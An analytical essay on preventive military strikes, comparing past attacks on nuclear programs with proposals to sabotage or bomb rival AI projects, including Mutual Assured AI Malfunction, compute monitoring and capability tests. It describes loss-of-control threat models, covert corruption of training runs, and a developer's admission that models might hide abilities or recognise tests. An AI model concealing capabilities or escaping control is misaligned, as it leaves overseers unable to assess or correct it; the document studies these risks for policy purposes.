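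The Osirak raid killed so few people that the deaths hardly affect the threshold. It depends almost entirely on whether the raid reduced the danger from a real program by more than it would have increased the danger from an Iraq that was not otherwise going to build a bomb. Critics of the raid can treat Iraq's later secret program as a measure of *b*, while defenders can treat it as evidence that Saddam was always going to try to build a bomb, which raises *p*.

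Iraq in 2003 is the clearest failure. The table favors the war by assuming that conquest would remove the whole danger and provoke nobody. Even so, and even if Saddam had been certain to kill 500,000 people, the 280,000 or more violent deaths since the invasion put the threshold at 56 percent. At the lower figure for the harm he would have done, no evidence could have justified the war. The leaders who chose it presumably expected it to do much less harm, and that mistake misled them as much as their mistake about the weapons. If they had expected it to do only 0.05 times the harm it would prevent, their threshold would have been 5 percent, and the intelligence of October 2002 would have cleared it easily.

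Supporters of the invasion can count the lives it saved by removing Saddam as a benefit. Stern and Wiener cite a 2003 estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 Iraqi civilians saved a year, based on the assumptions that Saddam would have kept killing at his earlier rate and that whatever replaced him would kill nobody. On those assumptions, the total over twenty years would be 200,000 to 400,000 people, about as many as the violence after the invasion killed.

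For Iran, the answer depends heavily on which deaths are attributed to the first strike. The twelve days of June 2025 killed about 1,100 people, or at most 0.02 on this scale. Adding the second war, including the fighting in Lebanon, brings the total to between 9,000 and 13,000. At the upper end, if the bombing delayed a weapon only briefly, *c* is larger than *e* and the attack fails the test however likely an Iranian bomb was. Someone who thinks the second war would have happened anyway, and that Iran was more likely than not to build a bomb, can reasonably conclude that the attack passes.

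Missed threats have so far led to fewer deaths than the largest false alarm, the one that preceded the Iraq war. By Bollfrass's count, intelligence agencies have underestimated nuclear programs far more often than they have exaggerated them, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is some reason to tolerate missed threats, but not a conclusive one, because one bomb on a large city could kill more people than the Iraq war did.

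### Programs that nobody attacked

The most important number in the model is how often a suspected program would have produced a weapon if left alone. Nobody can check this for a program that has been attacked. Miller could grade the forecasts of the 1950s because the United States did not bomb the suspected programs. Analysts had wrongly suspected Japan, Sweden, West Germany and four other countries at least twice each, and the mistakes became obvious as the years passed without a bomb. If somebody had bombed Japan's reactors in 1958, people might now cite the attack as a case of successful prevention.

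Comparing programs that governments attacked with ones they left alone doesn't solve the problem, because governments don't choose their targets at random. Fear of an attack may also have led some of the states that were left alone to stop their programs and others to continue.

Even a perfect record of one program would show only one of the ways it could have gone. In Bas and Coe's model, the outcome depends partly on when engineers happen to make a breakthrough and when spies happen to notice, so two identical programs could end differently, one with a bomb and the other with an agreement to stop. A warning that gave Iran a 30 percent chance of building a weapon would not be proved wrong whether or not Iran built one. Checking the accuracy of such estimates would require many warnings, each recorded with its probability before anyone acted. The governments that have launched these attacks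 have published very few.

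## Arguments for and against attacking AI projects

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries attacked them, whereas the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have large nuclear arsenals. Even so, some strategists think that either might attack the other's AI projects, and a few think that threatening such attacks could make the world safer. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and even more about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all of them.

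### Why a rival's AI might seem worth attacking

The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. A country that started six months before its rival would have made five years of progress at the old pace by the time the rival began.

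The leader might then use its AI to invent weapons. The leader might escape nuclear retaliation by learning to find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defense that stops nearly every warhead. Rivals would also fear smaller advances, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's essential services.

The developer might also lose control of its AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider likely if AI is left to improve itself at full speed. The country that won the race would then suffer along with everyone else, so an attacker could claim to be protecting even the country it attacked, a claim nobody could have made about an Iraqi bomb.

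An attacker could target an AI project's data centers, chips, software or staff. Or it could wait and attack a weapons program that AI had accelerated, such as a factory making AI-designed missile interceptors. Attacking the factory would be more like the nuclear cases. The attacker would need evidence of a particular weapon and would spare data centers that may also serve hospitals and banks.

Waiting also gives the attacker time to see whether the AI leads to a weapon at all. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, writes in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A country would have to turn it into wealth or military power, and sometimes that might prove unworkable. An AI project is therefore a step further from a weapon than other latent capability, because the AI would first have to be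 used to develop the means to build one.

But bombing a weapons factory would not prevent a loss of control, and cyberweapons don't need factories. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect superintelligence to speed up every kind of military research at once, so an attacker that destroyed one program might soon face five more. If they are right, only an attack on the AI project would come early enough, but if the later steps are as hard as Stokes thinks, there would often be time to wait for evidence of a weapon.

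### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and two colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable.

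Their steps run from spying to war. The comparisons in the last column are only rough.

| Step | What the attacker might do | Nuclear comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Read an AI company's messages or hack its employees' phones | The photographs of Al Kibar |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model | Stuxnet, software that damaged Iranian centrifuges |
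| Open cyberattack | Disable a data center's cooling or power | None in the four cases |
| Physical attack | Bomb a data center or its power plant | Osirak, Al Kibar and Natanz |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI | The 2026 war with Iran |

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and much of its advice is about avoiding escalation to that point. It recommends that governments tell each other beforehand which kinds of AI work would provoke which responses. They should build large data centers far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks one that only runs chatbots. They should also agree not to bury or fortify data centers. This is modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the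 other.

MAIM looks more attractive when compared with the alternatives. A voluntary pause in AI development would give every government a reason to cheat, because no one could check or punish the others. If the United States built a giant secret project to reach superintelligence first, China could find the site by satellite and would be unlikely to wait for the project to succeed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that the race itself creates the danger of war. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not the practice has a name, so it is better for them to do it under rules that both sides understand.

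They also hope that the threat of sabotage will give states a reason to accept inspections, which could eventually replace spying. As with nuclear programs, this works only if a state that accepts limits can expect to be left alone.

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Strictly speaking, those attacks were preventive rather than preemptive. The comparison also looks weaker now, because the second war with Iran began five months later.

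Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar future, "Threat of Sabotage", in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. In their scenario, each side must be able to detect forbidden work and stop it faster than the other side can secretly finish it. Security at AI companies has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see in. Sabotage might also eventually stop working, because each attack shows the victim a weakness to repair.

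They rate the risk of war in this future as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They prefer an international agreement that would let governments jointly halt dangerous AI work. They rate both risks as low under such an agreement but admit that it would be hard to reach. The two futures overlap, because the steps that would make mutual sabotage more stable, such as monitoring chips and dismantling some data centers, would also help governments enforce a halt.

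### Would the threat deter anyone?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI development involves no equally obvious event, because a country can enlarge its data centers and automate its research gradually, and no single step would clearly justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

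The power grid case is a good example of useful ambiguity, but no country shuts down a rival's grid by accident. AI companies, however, routinely automate more of their research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI systems. A company could move from assisted to fully automated research without being sure when it happened.

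Sabotage is also hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not it could identify the saboteur. But they also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. An anonymous attack makes a poor warning because, if a training run fails for no obvious reason, the engineers may blame a software fault and start again.

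The political scientist Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the think tank RAND raised what seems to me—

on the evidence so far—the hardest objection to answer. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarize it, a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, and a state that ignores the threat and suffers sabotage also loses its AI program. Suppose sabotage works nine times in ten and does no other harm. A state that races still has a one-in-ten chance of winning, while a state that obeys has none.

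Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face escalating attacks. They add that sabotage would be useful even if it deterred nobody, because it would slow the rival and reveal its intentions. The first answer works only if the penalty exceeds the loss of the project, which pushes both sides toward the most dangerous steps. The second amounts to accepting repeated preventive attacks in place of deterrence, as Israel has done with Iran.

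In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. He gives a 60 percent chance that China would then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and raising or lowering each by ten percentage points changes the result to 39 or 15 percent.

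He argues that China might never need to attack, because it could expect to stay close behind by stealing or copying American models. Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because it has much less hope of keeping up in AI.

### Is it self-defense?

Rehman and his colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is itself coercing its rivals, who may defend themselves. They expect international norms to change once governments understand what is at stake.

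This claim is weak under current law, though norms may well change. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and even Schmitt's generous test requires an irrevocable commitment to attack. It also has the same weakness as Israel's June 2025 letter to the Security Council.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, suggests a narrower role for force in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He wants countries to agree on safety standards first. A coalition could then threaten a state whose violations created a clear and imminent danger. This wouldn't satisfy the UN Charter without the Security Council's approval, but the accused state would know the rules beforehand.

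### Fearon's doubts about the power shift

James Fearon's commitment problem explains why a declining state might attack a rising one. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he doubts that AGI would shift power enough to make such an attack worthwhile, because nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

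To overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them before they reached their targets. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. The threatened state could add decoys, hide submarines in large lakes or give its missiles unpredictable paths. Even if missile defenses became nearly perfect, the threatened state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

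He also objects that people arguing about AGI assume it could have any power the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he argues, no defense would be good enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They say that people guessing what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal are like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but if nobody can estimate what superintelligence could do, nobody can estimate how much safer an attack would make the world either.

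A country might also gain a great deal without neutralizing its rival's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance" and give the example of a cyberweapon used against essential services. Fearon answers that a nuclear state can resist blackmail over its vital interests by threatening to escalate. He accepts that AGI might help a country seize less important territory. That would be a serious loss for whoever held the territory, but it is a poor reason to risk a nuclear war.

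His argument doesn't address a loss of control, on which he says he has no considered view. The case for bombing a data center because its AI might escape doesn't depend on any claim about submarines. But an escaped AI would also endanger the country that owns the data center, so that country has its own reason to stop if others can persuade it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments would accept a double-digit chance of disaster rather than lose the race. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

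### Attacking a country that can hit back

Stokes and his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), brought this debate to a wider public in August 2026. CNAS proposes an exercise to study "when and how the United States might intervene" against Chinese work on AGI, which falls well short of recommending an attack. Its other proposals include talks on AI with allies and China, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

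According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes writes in the report that the country behind in the race could sabotage the leader by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He has also discussed strikes on data centers, which he calls the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French website Developpez in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Some headlines left out such warnings, including the one on Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

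There is a good case for rehearsing intervention against AI projects. When American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, they identified objections that helped defeat the idea. But Beijing can easily take a public proposal for such a rehearsal as a sign that Washington is considering intervention.

William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called strikes on Chinese data centers extremely reckless because they could start a war between two nuclear powers. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, cites him in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026). Speaking for himself, Hu argues that China should treat any such attack as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region and firing conventionally armed intercontinental missiles at targets in the United States. He also wants China to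 have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

Hu says that threats like these make war less likely, and they may discourage a strike. But they could also make a war much worse, because American officers who saw an intercontinental missile approaching could not be sure that its warhead was conventional.

Rendall and colleagues share some of Hartung's doubts. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not end the program. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A government might accept that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race could raise the risk of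 war in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Under the threshold formula for strikes, the case for attacking depends heavily on which disaster someone fears most. Suppose that a nuclear war would do as much harm as a rival's superintelligence, and that a strike would halve the harm from the superintelligence and provoke no new program. If the strike has a 10 percent chance of starting such a war, a government should be at least 20 percent sure that the danger is real before it attacks. If the chance of war is 30 percent, it should be at least 60 percent sure.

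If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone and a nuclear war would be only a tenth as bad, the thresholds fall to 2 and 6 percent. People who expect extinction can therefore justify an attack with very little evidence, much as Cheney could with his one percent doctrine. The assumption that a strike would halve the danger deserves the most scrutiny, because other countries would go on building AI and the attacked country might start again in secret and with less care.

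### Protection, threats and reassurance

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a frightened government might attack because it believes he is wrong. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it is, and he describes three ways to discourage an attack.

A country can make an attack on its AI projects seem unlikely to work by hiding the projects, strengthening them or keeping spare capacity elsewhere, including in allied countries. It might also destroy a rival's means of attack first, though that could start the war it wants to avoid. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed.

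Threats of retaliation may be cheaper. Mueller doubts that threatening to damage the attacker's own AI would deter an attack, because a country losing the race might gladly trade its weaker program for the leader's stronger one. Larger threats are harder to believe, especially after a small attack that nobody can trace. Hu's proposal is an extreme example of this approach.

The leading country can also make peace more attractive to its rival, for example by sharing technology or showing the rival what it is building. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because its position seemed desperate. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race for good might see their own position the same way.

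These approaches can conflict. A country that fortifies its data centers becomes harder to attack, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of fortification could convince rivals that the country is seeking dominance. Mueller replies in effect that most measures to make AI projects more resilient threaten nobody. He seems right about spare capacity in allied countries, but a huge underground data center would be much harder to explain to rivals.

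He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. The US government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies have a strong incentive to impress investors. Talks with China may be easier to arrange. CNAS notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

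*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines reassurance in more detail, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. This is Fearon's commitment problem in an extreme form. Breaking a promise that would do the United States serious harm today might do it almost none once AI had made the country vastly richer and stronger. A future president might also want different things, and a rival has to consider whoever will be in office when the AI is ready.

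The United States could make public promises, change how officials approve the use of powerful AI, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models must follow. Delaney suggests a strong version of the last measure, in which the AI must refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build a new AI without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits. The AI would also have to resist its own government, which is a problem for anyone who already fears losing control of it.

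Hendrycks and Khoja think states can't trust a rival with superintelligence, and that American assurances would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest concede that reassurance would be very difficult if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. But real governments would be less certain. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such power is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 percent chance that it would use it to crush China. The combined risk is 12.5 percent. If reassurance lowers the last figure to 25 percent and the others stay the same, the combined risk falls to about 6 percent. That could be enough to prevent an attack that might lead to nuclear war.

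Critics might call this a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would be doing it for its own safety. During the Cold War, the country sometimes gave up a better chance of winning a nuclear war to make one less likely.

### The facts in dispute

The most important disagreement is about speed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, recursive AI improvement would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks. In early 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought that China was only about six months behind the United States, that progress was fairly steady, and that China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. If the gap stays small, neither country has much reason to attack. AI companies' records would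 help settle the disagreement about speed, because they could show how much faster research goes when AI does more of it.

Governments also need to know whether AI threatens nuclear forces. Navies can test part of this by having searchers with the best available AI try to find their submarines. As Fearon says, nobody can test a complete disarming strike, but a country whose submarines kept evading detection in such trials would have less to fear from a rival's AI.

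If developers could show that they can control AI that does its own research, an attacker could no longer claim to be acting for everyone's safety. A serious failure of control would strengthen that claim, but it might also persuade both governments to stop without an attack.

The hardest thing to learn is how a nuclear power would respond to sabotage of its AI projects. Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down, while Hu wants China to strike American soil. An exercise like the one Stokes proposes could show how American officials might choose under pressure, but it would show much less about Chinese leaders, who would not take part.

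## Could an AI capability warning be reliable enough to act on?

A government willing to attack a rival's AI project would still need good evidence that the project was dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and test samples of it, and a bomb needs about as much material now as it did decades ago. AI has no comparable material to measure, so outsiders have to infer what a model can do from chip counts, estimates of a site's power use, photographs of buildings and test scores. The relationship between computing power and capability also changes every year.

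### What satellites can show

Large data centers are at least easy to see. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye wrote the study for Epoch AI, an American research group.

AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary servers, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each roof to work out how much power the computers below could use. They excluded one of the site's three zones because it had few cooling towers, and found four apparently finished buildings in the other two. Colored blurs around the cooling fans in one image showed that the fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, also cites parked cars as a sign that one of the buildings had opened. Three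 of the four were running by August 2026.

The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use about four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

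Even at the top of that wide range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's power. A government worried that Horinger had overtaken the largest American site could safely dismiss that worry, unless Huawei had disguised the cooling equipment or installed much better chips than anyone knew it had.

Measuring a whole country's capacity is much harder than measuring one site. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. They counted more than 1,000 sites, building by building. To rule out a secret project, an analyst has to be sure that the list of sites is complete, which isn't necessary when studying a known site such as Horinger.

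Analysts also can't tell from cooling towers whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its chips without something like a rule that makes suppliers identify their customers. Analysts could infer the purpose of the reactor at Al Kibar because it had no plausible civilian use, whereas a data center has thousands.

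### How much computing a dangerous model needs

Even a perfect count of chips would help only someone who knew how many it takes to train a dangerous model. California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of total arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that this measure is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm it without the developer having to reveal how the model works. But it also describes the measure as an imperfect guide to risk, because some models that take a lot of computing are harmless and some that take little may be dangerous.

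On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing it used. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

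If outsiders overestimated what Anthropic used, they probably also overestimated what a rival would need to catch up, and so paid too little attention to small sites. A secret project with a tenth of Horinger's working chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would complete 10²⁶ operations in six months to a year, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and would use about 17 megawatts. A satellite could photograph the building, but an analyst would have little reason to single it out. To catch up, the project would also need methods as efficient as Anthropic's, which the company believes are better than its competitors'.

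*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates of the computing behind Claude, replied by lowering his figure for one group of models from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. He added that the strongest Claude models may well have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in models that need that much computing, monitoring large sites could still detect them for a while.

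How long that lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although their results for different groups of models range from no improvement to fiftyfold. If uranium behaved the same way, the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb would fall to about 4 kilograms within a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing power to detect the same capability.

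Developers have better measures of capability, but outsiders can't make these measurements themselves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had released his company's record a month earlier. He proposed that AI companies set limits based partly on loss, and exceed each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

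Loss doesn't account for the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. That stage can add a lot of ability with little computing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, probably used less than a tenth as much computing as the first stage of GPT-4o's training. The total number of training operations therefore understates what such a model can do.

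### Errors in capability tests

Testing a finished model avoids having to guess its capability from chips, but tests can overstate or understate the danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters turned off. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it.

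AI looked far more helpful when the tasks were on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A government that relied on those scores would have had good reason to fear that AI was enabling amateurs to make viruses. The laboratory trial suggests that this would have been a false alarm, at least for mid-2025 models.

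But the trial doesn't show that those models were safe. So few people finished that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people got through with AI than without it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants were also beginners, whereas a government's weapons program would employ trained scientists and could use newer models.

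Tests have similar trouble detecting a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. Ho and colleagues built a detector that looks for one in published test scores. On simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in an average of 38 percent of simulations where the pace had not changed. If a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival's pace of progress has doubled, an alarm should raise that only to 23 percent, even if the detector never misses a real case. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. The detector would also miss a secret model, since nobody would publish its scores.

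People with access to a company's internal evidence can still be unsure. METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. They thought the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

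METR had much more access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. METR attributed about 80 percent of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing power Anthropic would have given its researchers.

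A foreign government trying to tell whether a rival had begun an "intelligence recursion" would face the same question, usually with less information. Its spies might steal the company's files but would also have to interpret them.

### Developers' thresholds

A rival government would be mistaken to treat the warning thresholds that AI companies set for themselves as red lines, because crossing one may not mean that catastrophe is likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research by mid-July, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

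A developer can set a cautious threshold because it responds by adding safeguards, such as tighter security and closer monitoring, which do little harm if the worry proves unfounded. In the model used earlier for military strikes, a safeguard that has a cost of 0.005, halves the harm and provokes nobody is worthwhile at a 1 percent chance of danger. A government that bombed a data center on the same evidence would be following Cheney's one percent doctrine.

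Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and might recognize tests more often than it thinks. A reassuring test result could therefore miss a threat. But a rival that treated every reassuring result as proof of concealment would repeat the CIA's mistake over Iraq's mobile plants.

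Supporters of MAIM, the proposal to deter AI projects with threats of sabotage, can reply that they don't need to guess what AI companies want, because several say openly that they hope to build superintelligence. Their aims are clearer than Iran's were, but a government can't learn from these statements how close a company is or whether it will succeed.

### What a strike would achieve

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck commercial data centers in the Gulf. The attacks damaged buildings and interrupted online services that local businesses relied on. They confirmed that data centers are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence of what an attack would do to an AI project, because these sites mainly served ordinary customers.

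To set back a whole country's AI work, an attacker would have to destroy much of its computing power. Cottier and Bye estimate that by August Horinger had used about 11 percent of the stock of Ascend 910Cs, the Huawei chips that provide most of the site's computing power. Destroying 80 percent of that stock would mean hitting seven or eight sites of Horinger's size. They found only two other sites in China that are probably as large, so the attacker would have to hit more than that. China also has other AI chips.

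Trained models would probably survive an attack. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Its developer can keep copies in several countries. The researchers would also keep their knowledge, unless the attacker killed them, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists.

The target would lose the capacity to train new models and run many copies of existing ones, but better algorithms would gradually make up for the loss. A developer that loses 80 percent of its computing power needs a fivefold gain in efficiency to do what it could do before. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, that takes ln 5 / ln 6 = 0.9 years, or about 11 months, even without replacing any chips.

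This assumes that the target benefits from the world's progress by reading published research, copying foreign models or stealing secrets. If it had to make all the progress itself, the loss of computing power would also slow its research. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. With the same labor and a fifth of the computing power, research would run at about half its former speed (0.2^0.45 ≈ 0.48), so the recovery would take about 22 months.

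| Annual gain in efficiency | Target shares in the progress | Target works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold, the older figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 18 months | 36 months |
| Sixfold, Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 11 months | 22 months |
| Fiftyfold, the top of their range | 5 months | 10 months |

At the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, efficiency doesn't improve at all, and the target can recover only by replacing its chips and buildings. The first buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of construction to full operation.

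In a close race, a delay of 11 months could put an attacker that had been six months behind into the lead. The country it attacked would know this and have a strong reason to bomb the attacker's data centers in return. For someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, the delay is valuable only if governments use it to agree on limits or developers use it to make their systems safer.

### The threshold for a nuclear-armed rival

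The threshold formula for strikes, *p*\* = (*c* + *b*) / (*e* + *b*), also applies to AI if the harm from a rival's dangerous AI is set to 1. As before, *c* is the cost of the attack, *e* is its benefit if the danger is real, and *b* is the harm from provocation if the danger is not real.

Suppose one official expects open strikes on a nuclear-armed rival to halve the danger but bring devastating retaliation. With *c* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.6 / 0.6, or 100 percent, so no warning could justify attacking. Another official is considering covert sabotage that the rival would probably not answer with force. With *c* = 0.02, *e* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.07 / 0.25, or 28 percent.

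The second official is more willing to attack despite expecting the attack to achieve less. The two disagree mainly about retaliation. If the first official expected the strikes to cause a loss of only 0.02, the threshold would fall from 100 percent to 20 percent. If the second expected a loss of 0.5, sabotage would never be worthwhile. Better intelligence about the rival's AI would not settle the disagreement, which depends on what the rival's leaders would do after an attack.

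They might also disagree about which disaster is worse. If the first official thought uncontrolled AI was ten times worse than a nuclear war, rather than equally bad, the relative harm of an attack would fall to 0.05 and the threshold to 25 percent.

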